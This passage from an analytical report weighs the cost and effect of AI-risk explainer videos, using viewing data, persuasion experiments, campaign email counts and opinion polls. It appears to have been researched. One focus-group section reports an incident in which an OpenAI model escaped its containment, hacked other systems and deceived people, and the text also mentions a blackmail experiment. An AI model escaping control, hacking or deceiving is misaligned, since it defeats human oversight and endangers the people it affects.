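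Abramovitch partly agreed. He said he would prefer 5 or 6 million hour-long viewings to 100 million two-minute ones. That makes an hour-long viewing worth between 17 and 20 two-minute ones, though it is 30 times as long. He considered this close enough to proportional for a first estimate. Dickens suggested valuing each viewing by the logarithm of the minutes watched, which would make an hour-long viewing worth only about six two-minute ones. This rule gives a one-minute viewing no value, so it would need adjusting for short clips.

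Dickens also used the published data to rank the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36, Species with 35, Miles with 7, Rational Animations with 5 and Doom Debates with 1. The finding that clips are poor value therefore depended on Abramovitch's choice of unit, and on a mistake about how long people watched them. Counting views has the opposite bias, in favor of clips, because someone who swipes a clip away after two seconds counts as much as someone who watches a whole documentary.

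Abramovitch defended minutes as a measure by asking when anyone had taken action because of a one-minute video. Trazzi replied in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) that if action is the goal, evaluators should count actions. He pointed to a May 2025 video by Siliconversations about how quickly viewers could write to their representatives with a tool from ControlAI. The emails were the whole point of the video, and it led to more than 2,000 of them from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40. From conversations with the people involved, Trazzi believes that ControlAI's video with Rational Animations produced far fewer emails from 1.4 million views. Counting actions works well for a campaign group, but, as Trazzi recognised, it would miss the effect of a video that first interests someone in a subject they then spend years learning about.

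None of these units separates newcomers from the already convinced. A million viewer-minutes could be ten minutes from each of 100,000 people who had never heard the argument, or 100 minutes from each of 10,000 fans. The audience score could favour newcomers, but Abramovitch used it to favour Miles's technical viewers, many of whom were probably already interested in AI safety. He thinks people often need one to three years of contact with such ideas before they change career, so time spent on interested people isn't wasted. That is a reasonable way to look for future researchers, but a donor who wants to reach unconvinced voters would need quite different scores. Dickens proposed giving more credit to views above a channel's usual number.

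### The accounts for AI in Context

80,000 Hours has published unusually clear costs for its first two long videos. Messinger reports that the AI 2027 video took about $50,000 in direct costs and about 450 staff hours, for a total of about $160,000. Direct costs for the MechaHitler video were higher, at about $64,000, mainly because studios and crews cost more in the San Francisco Bay Area and the team spent more on travel and props. Messinger assumed the same staff hours and put the total at about $174,000.

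| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Hours watched by late December 2025 | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.42 |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |

Messinger gives the second cost per hour as $0.39, but $174,000 divided by 419,000 hours is just under $0.42, a difference too small to affect any decision. The sources differ more on the first video, which cost only $126,000 according to figures Aric Floyd gave Abramovitch and Austin. The direct costs are nearly identical, so almost all of the gap comes from how each source valued staff time. If both counted the same 450 hours, Floyd's figures work out to about $167 an hour and Messinger's to about $244.

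Even the higher total may be too low. Two full-time employees work about 720 hours in nine weeks, and the team also needs time to recover after a launch and to develop ideas that it later drops. A donor funding a channel like this would have to pay for that time too.

The videos have become cheaper per hour of viewing because people kept watching them. By March 2026 the first had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million, 80,000 Hours reports. If the average viewing time stayed the same, the cost fell to about 10 cents an hour for the first video and 37 cents for the second. Continued viewing also gives older channels an advantage in any ranking. Liron Shapira of Doom Debates complained that Abramovitch was comparing the first year of some projects with the first ten years of others, and that the same method would have given Nvidia a low score in its first year. Abramovitch didn't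 want to give credit for future growth, because every maker would predict plenty of it. Both have a point, and comparing each channel's first year would avoid the problem.

The two AI in Context videos cost almost the same to make, but an hour of viewing cost nearly four times as much for the second. The same team made both, so the difference came mostly from how many people watched, which nobody could have known in advance. The team had expected at most 50,000 views for the first video. At about nine and a half minutes per view, an hour of viewing would then have cost around $20, more than Abramovitch's figure of $6 an hour for paying people to watch. His list also contains channels that found an audience and leaves out people who spent a year making videos that nobody watched. A donor choosing among new creators will probably fund some of those people.

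Messinger doesn't know how valuable these hours are. Viewers are less likely than readers of the 80,000 Hours website to be the people the charity is looking for, and they probably pay less attention. But they are less likely to have found the charity without the video. Messinger thinks an hour of viewing could be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour of reading. The equivalent of one reading hour would then cost between 34 cents and $34 for the first video, and between $1.25 and $125 for the second. Even at the lowest of these values for an hour of viewing, Messinger says, the cost compares well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile.

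### Attempts to improve the estimates

Some works missing from the original list also look cheap. Trazzi argued for Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film *Writing Doom*, which had reached 500,000 views and, he believed, cost less than $20,000 to make. If viewers watched a third of it on average, that is at least 225 viewer-minutes per dollar, though the cost probably leaves out much of Shepherd's own time. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public mainly through newspapers and magazines, calculated 254 minutes per dollar for its articles, but admitted that this might be too high. The reader numbers came mostly from circulation figures, and many people who buy a newspaper never read a particular article.

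An economics student at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a proposal on Manifund asking for $14,800 to test the quality scores. The plan was to hold eight watch parties in Berkeley with ten people each and see how well they understood the videos and whether they wanted to learn more. Three trained raters would score transcripts and comments from about 50 videos, and four experts would check the scoring guide. This would replace some of Abramovitch's guesses about fidelity with evidence. But the watch parties couldn't show how many people would click on a video on their own or how soon they would stop watching, because participants would be paid $40 an hour to watch.

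## What watching changes

Several researchers have asked people for their opinions just before and just after showing them something about AI risk. On average, people thought the danger was greater afterwards. But most of these studies used headlines, articles or a live talk, and in nearly all of them the researchers asked their last questions in the same session. The studies are better evidence that the argument can persuade people than that a YouTube video changes what they think for long, let alone what they do.

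### Knowledge

It is hard to say whether viewers understand AI risk better after watching, because researchers have mostly asked people for their opinions rather than asking them to explain the subject. When they did test comprehension, they did so to exclude people who hadn't paid attention. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions about the texts right. That makes sense in an experiment on wording, but YouTube audiences include people who watch a third of a video and misunderstand it.

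The closest thing to a proper trial of videos tested beliefs about chatbots' minds rather than about catastrophe. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) used answers from 604 of the 611 people recruited. About a quarter watched nothing, and the rest watched a video that presented chatbots as machines, tools or companions. The companion video affected which mental capacities people thought the software had. The groups that watched a video took only about five minutes longer to finish the study, so a short video can evidently change what people think an AI system is. Makers of explainers could do this by accident. Asmongold, for example, took the blackmail results as a possible sign of sentience, although the argument for AI risk doesn't depend on AI being sentient.

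The Existential Risk Observatory has come closest to measuring awareness. It asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, showed them an article or video about AI, and asked again. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) reports that between 26% and 64% of participants, depending on the article or video, then mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher. The average was 40%. This is partly a test of short-term memory, since participants had just read or watched something about AI, so it is perhaps more striking that most people's lists showed no such change.

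### Belief

In the same study, 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten surveys of 50, estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they watched or read material on AI risk. The material predated the recent boom in explainers and included warnings from Elon Musk, a video by the YouTube star PewDiePie, and items from CNN, Vox and The Washington Post. The increase was about 4.8 percentage points larger for videos than for articles, but the videos also had different speakers and scripts, so the medium may not explain the difference.

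In April 2023 the Observatory's follow-up tested seven more items on 350 Americans. The average estimate rose by about 4 to 11 points after each one. The biggest rise followed Yudkowsky's essay in *Time* calling for a shutdown of AI development. After CNN's interview with the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the average rose by 9 points but the median moved much less, which suggests that a minority changed their answers a lot and many barely did.

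Neither study had a control group. Participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see, and some people will give a higher number the second time just because they have spent ten minutes thinking about extinction. The first study also didn't check how long the change lasted. Otto instead cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

The best evidence comes from three randomised experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. In the experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), people saw five headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to humanity or about its present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe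 by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases are small, but people saw only five headlines. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, which could be chance after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Whichever headlines they saw, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

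This weakens the complaint made by SciShow's critics and others, but doesn't refute it. One person can easily hold two worries at once, whereas parliamentary timetables and channel schedules have less room, and an experiment on individuals can't show which topics they leave out.

A longer text can have a larger effect. In a separate part of the study on anthropomorphic language, 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, and they lost confidence in safety testing. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising given what they had read. One possible reason is that the researchers used different statements about control before and after, which could have hidden a change in opinion. The questions about safety testing also differed,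 but the question about society was the same both times, so that finding is the most reliable of the three.

The study's main experiment, with 718 other people, compared neutral texts that described AI in human terms with versions that didn't. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. Video makers who worry about saying that a model "wants" something may therefore not need to, at least as far as immediate persuasion goes.

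The most useful results on who can still be persuaded come from Nate Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares argued his case for 13 minutes, spent about 35 minutes discussing objections raised by the host, Greg Kestin, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares report that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of people didn't change their answer.

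| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern makes sense, since newcomers had more to learn. The fall among experts amounts to two people, so it may mean nothing, or they may have taken Kestin's counterarguments more seriously, such as his suggestion that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. If the same pattern holds for videos, each minute of viewing changes newcomers' opinions more than fans'. Still, these newcomers had chosen to attend a talk about everyone dying, and they were no more sceptical beforehand than the rest of the audience. There was also no comparison group, and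 people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll.

### Worry

Belief and worry don't always rise together. In the Observatory's follow-up, concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0–10 scale. The items from CNN and *The Economist* raised it most and a Fox News video raised it least, although that video raised people's extinction estimates about as much as *The Economist*'s item did. More than 80% of participants trusted *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time* to some degree, compared with about 58% for Fox News. With so few items, the link between trust and persuasion is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a trusted science presenter can persuade people in ways a campaign group can't.

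Studies can also make worry look easier to produce than it is. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 people one of four texts that took about three minutes to read, and 79% said they were more concerned afterwards. But Wilson didn't measure concern beforehand and instead asked people how the text had changed it, which invites them to report a change. Twenty of the participants were also his friends and family. A story about gradually losing control scored higher than an explanation of why AI systems might pursue goals too literally, but the differences between the four texts were small enough to be chance, so the result gives little support to makers who prefer stories.

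People who worry about AI risk may still do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and can't connect a story about the whole species with their own lives.

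Focus groups in summer 2026 suggest a way around this. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women rated messages as they heard them. The script began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, before turning to catastrophe. In July it relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

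For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of this, many were horrified, and the catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to people on both sides. The script also admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction, and it dropped a weak claim that AI makes people dumber, so the incident may not be the only reason for the change. Focus groups are also too small to show how large the effect would be among voters. Still, the finding is a problem for the common kind of explainer that relies on famous signatories, because it may work best on viewers who already trust such people.

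Participants in the first round supported six proposed policies, including government tests of AI systems, incident reporting and an emergency off switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners don't need to convince people that AI could cause extinction to win support for moderate rules. They may need to do so to win support for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which would require people to give up far more.

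### Careers

Most of the evidence on careers is testimony. Three people in Abramovitch's poll said they work in AI safety because of Rob Miles's videos, and about half of the answers to AI Safety Support's survey probably came from his audience. A survey of how everyone in the field got started would very likely find more such people. But it would miss viewers who considered the work and did something else, and it would be hard to tell who would have entered the field anyway.

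Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, an AI safety research training programme, rose about twentyfold in three years. Videos may have contributed, but so did chatbots used by millions of people and the heavy news coverage of them. MATS's acceptance rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. With places this scarce, a video that inspires one more good applicant may change who does the research more than how many people do it.

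*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes a rare attempt to check on people months later, though after interviews rather than videos. The interviewer emailed AI researchers five or six months after discussing alignment with them. About half (51%) said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Strangely, nobody in the second group had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. A personal conversation with a specialist is very different from a video, but the result suggests that what people say immediately afterwards may not predict what they will do.

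It also matters which jobs people move into. A commenter on Messinger and Floyd's launch announcement followed the links from the AI 2027 video to 80,000 Hours' job listings and found that three of the top five were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The commenter estimated that tens of thousands of people would follow this path if 1% of viewers considered changing career. The 1% is a guess, but the objection is a good one, because the video warns about a race between AI companies and some of the viewers it moves most may end up working for them. 80,000 Hours has long recommended safety jobs at these companies. The commenter replies that some of this work has helped the companies ship products and build more capable systems, yet a simple count of career changes would treat every one of these jobs as a success.

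### Messages to lawmakers

Political action is easier to count. The Siliconversations video that led to more than 2,000 emails remains the clearest case of viewers doing what a video asked. ControlAI, whose tool those viewers used, counted more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers in its report on 2025, and a later page puts the total at over 195,000. One American viewer can easily account for three of these messages by writing to two senators and a representative. The totals also include messages from people who found the tool through a newsletter or a friend.

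The effect of the messages is harder to measure. The best figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, written by two members of a group that works with ControlAI, who declare the conflict of interest. By May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians, including members of the devolved legislatures, had signed a statement that recognises the extinction risk from AI and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, which by themselves won an estimated five to ten of those signatures, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

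Meetings worked far better than the emails. About three staff members held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians who hadn't already backed the campaign signed after one. If the 2,000 messages from Siliconversations' viewers succeeded at the same rate as the emails, they would produce one or two signatures, about as many as two to four meetings would. This may underestimate the messages' effect, since politicians who have heard from constituents may be more willing to accept a meeting.

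Campaigns might also need to send many more letters. The same analysis describes Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which got around 200,000 people to write to their members of Parliament about climate change, starting in 2005. That is roughly 310 letters for each member, whereas ControlAI's 10,000 emails would come to about 15 each if they had all gone to the House of Commons. The Climate Change Act became law in 2008, but the Big Ask also had a coalition of more than 100 organisations behind it, and politicians already took climate change seriously.

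ControlAI's campaign has led to some parliamentary activity, including two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons hadn't considered it by early May. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* also attributes a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament to the group's work. Most of this seems to come from briefings, so at most the videos helped to build the public side of the campaign.

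A larger test began in 2026, when general-audience creators backed a pledge. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks people to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and lists Kurzgesagt, the engineer Mark Rober and The Infographics Show among its supporters. Team Human says its creators have more than 300 million subscribers, a total that must count many people more than once. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. Kurzgesagt, whose 2024 film gave viewers nothing to do about AI, is now asking them to sign. If the organisers published how many signatures came from each creator's link, readers could see whether audiences who came for physics or engineering stunts are willing to act on AI.

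### Possible harms

Frightening millions of people could do harm even if the danger is real. In the comments on *Paper Summary*, someone planning a similar project didn't want success to mean that "X% more people now have a new nightmare to stress them out". Someone replied that nobody in the Observatory's experience had become very stressed. The replier had felt distressed at times after first hearing the argument, but had never regretted being told and thought others had a right to know too. That is a reasonable case for honesty but weak evidence about anxiety, because a viewer who sleeps badly for a month is unlikely to write to the Observatory. The experiments don't fill this gap, since they measured concern as an opinion rather than as a state of health.

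Watching might also make people fatalistic, and someone who thinks extinction is certain has little reason to write to a senator. The Harvard audience showed no sign of this. Its median estimate of the risk rose to about 70%, but the share who thought reducing it should be a global priority rose slightly too, from 93% to 96%. However, agreeing with a statement takes little effort, and people who had given up hope would probably not have come.

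Readers of the alarming articles lost confidence in safety testing, which could be a harm or a benefit. If the tests are poor, these readers were right to trust them less. But distrust can extend to regulation too. Some liberals in Engagious's focus groups worried that officials would enforce new rules incompetently (one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?") or that companies would flout them.

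There is little evidence so far that the videos divide the public along party lines. Merve Hickok's complaint about polarisation concerned policymakers and the money behind the opposing camps. Engagious found one version of the message that worked with men and women of both ideologies. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly, but they liked specific measures better than the general idea. Professionals refined that script in focus groups, so it is hardly typical of YouTube, but it shows that the subject needn't split people by party.

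The most serious accusation came after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that industry insiders, including OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the account is genuine, the alleged attacker was interested in the subject, but that doesn't show that the book caused the attack, and it isn't evidence about any video. Lehane also works for a company that many of these campaigners want to restrict.

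But the surveys don't show that the videos are harmless either. If a video drove one viewer in five million to violence, an experiment with 10,800 people would almost certainly miss it. Makers who tell a huge audience that a few well-known executives may get everyone killed can't assume that every viewer will respond peacefully.

### The missing measure

80,000 Hours doesn't know how much its videos achieve. After Messinger published the figures for the first two, a reader who works on animal charities asked what the team was evaluating for. The reader had seen many animal welfare documentaries but no clear evidence that they were a cost-effective way to help animals. In January 2026 Messinger replied that the reader was basically right. The team had no "end metric", and this was its biggest open question. She hoped to have an answer within a quarter or two, but 80,000 Hours doesn't seem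 to have published one.

Some people in the field would measure a video's effect by counting clicks. *Stop chasing views*, by the founder of Lens Academy, which offers courses on AI safety, tells creators that viewers who worry but don't change their behaviour haven't reduced the risk. It recommends tracking how many people each month follow a link to something useful, such as a course. This is easy to do and much more informative than a view count. But the measure over-represents people who were nearly ready to act, and creators could raise the number by asking for something easier, which the post warns against. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi suggested that 80,000 Hours and ControlAI check whether visits to their websites rose after particular videos. They could do this with records they presumably already have.

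A randomised trial would answer more. Researchers could pay some people to watch AI in Context's first video and others to watch a documentary of the same length, then question both groups a month later. The documentary could be about AI but leave out the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) made a similar comparison with AI experts, giving some warnings to read and others a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk.

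The researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 40% to 45% in the share who think the risk is serious. Participants in the study of anthropomorphic language each received $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average, slightly longer than the video. At that rate, 3,000 participants would cost about $50,000, roughly what AI in Context spent on the video apart from staff time. Most people on YouTube don't watch to the end, but paid participants would, so a third group could see only the first nine and a half minutes.

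## What the public still does not know

Polls show what people still don't know after years of explainers and news, though they can't isolate what people learned from any one video. By late September 2026, nearly three quarters of Americans worried that AI might threaten human survival, but few voters ranked AI among their main concerns, and most people misunderstood how a chatbot works. Someone can hear of AI risk without worrying about it, and can worry without giving it priority or being able to explain why a machine would harm anyone. Reports of polls often fail to separate awareness, worry, priority and understanding.

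### Having heard of AI risk

Almost every American has heard of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 48% said they had heard or read a lot about it and another 48% said a little (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). The share who had heard a lot was up from 26% in 2022 but had barely risen since June 2025. Few people seem to associate AI with catastrophe straight away. When Pew asked what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, such as *The Terminator*.

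Finding out who has heard of AI risk is harder, because a question that mentions the risk suggests it to respondents. The Existential Risk Observatory instead uses the open question from its tests of articles and videos, which asks for the three most likely causes of human extinction, and counts anyone who names AI, robots or computers as aware. Its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share counted as aware rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024 and 24% by early 2026.

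With 300 participants, chance alone could put the latest figure off by about five points either way. The Observatory calls the method rough, since some people don't take the questions seriously. The question also mixes awareness of AI risk with how highly people rank it. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 American adults, 55% picked nuclear war as one of the likeliest causes of extinction, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Someone who knows Rob Miles's argument well but fears those three more would count as unaware. On the other hand, the Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and Prolific's users may follow technology more closely than most people.

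### Being worried

How many people say they are worried depends heavily on the question. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024 that had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put concern at 73%, but used different wording. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% called extinction likely.

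| Date | Source | Americans polled | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | AI "will cause" the end of the human race | 46% concerned |
| Nov.–Dec. 2024 | MarketingProfs, using YouGov data | 1,110 adults | The same | 36% concerned |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity going extinct because of AI | 27% think it likely |
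| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Adults nationwide | Future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival | 73% concerned |

Worry therefore didn't necessarily double between 2024 and 2026. People can easily be concerned about something that could happen but probably won't. Calling extinction likely is a much stronger claim, and far fewer people make it.

A comparison of polls with similar wording suggests a real rise in concern among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found in a poll from September 18–21, 2026, that 53% of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.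 Travis M.'s October 2025 finding of no significant political divide now looks out of date, although the questions differed.

Other polls from that autumn also found widespread worry. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) in mid-September, and two days later CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts that share at 64%, citing an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

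People's expectations for their own lives were more stable. Quinnipiac University found that 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The warnings about rogue AI before the September poll may have frightened people about the future without changing what they expected for themselves.

### Giving it priority

The Seismic Foundation's best-known finding, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer in April 2026, is that the public ranks existential risk lowest among potential concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

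Seismic's published figures complicate that claim. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which Seismic staff wrote with two colleagues from other organisations, reports that 60% of respondents worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. It also puts concern about losing control of AI at around 60% in various polls, including Seismic's own. By that measure, loss of control worried people about as much as jobs did.

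Existential risk also came last overall on a different measure, a message test that Seismic ran in October 2025 to find out what would make Americans sign a petition or contact a politician. The test used 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling. Existential risk came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's summary that it came last in every group is wrong.

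This method makes people choose between messages, so it shows which are stronger but not how strong any of them is. A message could come last and still move many people. Seismic also treated weapons of mass destruction as a separate theme, which did moderately well, even though AI safety groups count an AI-assisted biological attack among the catastrophes they warn about. The test shows that abstract talk of extinction is a poor way to get Americans to act, but it doesn't show that few people worry about catastrophe.

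In other surveys, extinction ranks below more familiar worries. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, but only 41% about some technology ending the human race. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest among the 16 concerns about AI in his October 2025 survey.

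The gap is wider when people weigh AI against other political issues. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought AI would probably cause human extinction left it out of their top two, and they made up a quarter of all voters. Some of them may feel that nothing can be done, and others may not really believe that extinction is likely. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked people for a probability of extinction, it noticed that many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they saw no existential risk from AI.

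The autumn's news doesn't seem to have changed this much. Days before the November midterm elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran at the top of Gallup's list. None of these polls repeated Seismic's message test, so extinction messages could have become more effective after September. Seismic's finding that AI ranks low among public problems has held up well, at least in the United States.

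People may care more once the technology affects them directly. EconoTimes mentions a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, which it considers the most exposed to AI. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed these results for the magazine, worries that only a crisis will make AI a priority for voters.

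### Understanding the argument

Most people know what chatbots do but not how they do it. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyzed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. It found that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Only 39% knew that they learn to write from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules for them. Just 28% knew that a chatbot answers by guessing which words should come next, and 45% thought it looked up the exact answer in a database. Random guessing among the four possible answers would have scored 25%. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

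"Guessing the next word" is an incomplete description, because companies also train their models to give answers that people prefer, and many chatbots can search the web. But the belief that programmers write a chatbot's rules matters a great deal for AI risk, because someone who holds it can reasonably respond to the whole argument by saying that programmers should write better rules.

People also overestimate their knowledge. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Although 59% of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works, respondents on average correctly judged only 48% of 12 statements about it, and random guessing would give about 50%. Daily users averaged 49%, though 82% of them said they understood the basics.

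Some gaps in public knowledge do not matter. YouGov (2026) found in April that only 34% of Americans knew what "LLM" stands for (large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots), but viewers could follow Miles's stop-button example without knowing that.

None of these surveys tests whether people understand the case for AI risk. A better survey would ask why a machine with no fear of death might resist being switched off, or what could go wrong if an AI did exactly what its training had rewarded. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* came closer than most polls by asking people why they agreed or disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, then sorting the reasons dissenters gave. Video makers could use such answers to choose their next subject.

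Wilson thinks sceptics mostly fail to understand the risks rather than disagree with the argument. He bases this on conversations with friends and family, who often told him that AI is just a machine and has no desires. He found that it often helped to explain why almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running. This experience is useful to a scriptwriter, but people may concede a point more readily to a worried friend than to a stranger. Some AI researchers also understand the argument well and still reject it.

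### What the videos teach

Twelve prominent English-language videos give a rough idea of what viewers are likely to learn. They are AI in Context's three long videos, Kurzgesagt's 2024 film, SciShow's sponsored episode, Miles's stop-button video, two from Species (on Anthropic's blackmail experiment and a civil war between AIs) and four from Rational Animations. The Rational Animations videos are about the alien message, an AI with a harmful persona, Clever Hans the horse, and how to supervise AI systems that know more than people.

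| Main subject | Videos |
|---|---|
| A story about a future catastrophe | 4 |
| Why powerful AI would be hard to control | 4 |
| An alarming experiment or real incident | 2 |
| How researchers test or supervise AI | 2 |
| Misuse, concentrated power, expert disagreement, or policy and its costs | 0 |

This is a small, non-random sample of well-documented videos, and sorting them by main subject leaves out what else they cover. The AI 2027 video includes experts who disagree and warns about concentrated power, and Kurzgesagt briefly mentions an engineered virus. Including Doom Debates, Hank Green's interviews or Michaël Trazzi's documentary about a California AI bill would have made policy or disagreement look more common. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that some videos backed by safety groups are about how to measure AI progress. *Memes > Doom* covered far more videos, but it sorted critical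 ones by type of harm and didn't examine which parts of the AI risk argument they explained.

The imbalance is greater in views. AI in Context's AI 2027 story and Species' video about the blackmail experiment each have more than 20 times as many views as the Clever Hans video had in August 2026. Makers who chase views will therefore tend to produce more stories and frightening videos, although the surveys suggest that viewers badly need to know how companies train and test their models.

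Safety research is another neglected subject. A viewer could watch hours of videos about AI escaping human control and never learn what researchers have tried or whether any of it has worked. They might conclude that nobody is working on the problem, or that the work is hopeless. Rational Animations' cartoon about supervision is a good corrective, but it covers only one research problem and is fairly technical.

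AI policy needs more explanation because so many people already support it. Quinnipiac University found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. On the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. But slowing down could mean a few weeks of testing or years without new medicines, and people might change their minds once they knew which. Similarly, The Argument found that voters would support a universal basic income if AI caused widespread harm, but its editor, Jerusalem Demsas, said their opinions might depend on whether the payment was $15,000 or $50,000. A campaign group that pays for a video has little reason to spend time on the drawbacks of its own proposal.

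Explainers also rarely make clear what experts disagree about. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed the concerns of nearly 4,000 researchers and found that most were preoccupied with everyday problems in how people use AI, not with apocalypse. Yet in the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cites, more than half of the researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. Both results can be right, because researchers can consider a disaster possible but worry mostly about something else. A presenter who reported only one of these surveys could make experts look either very worried or unconcerned.

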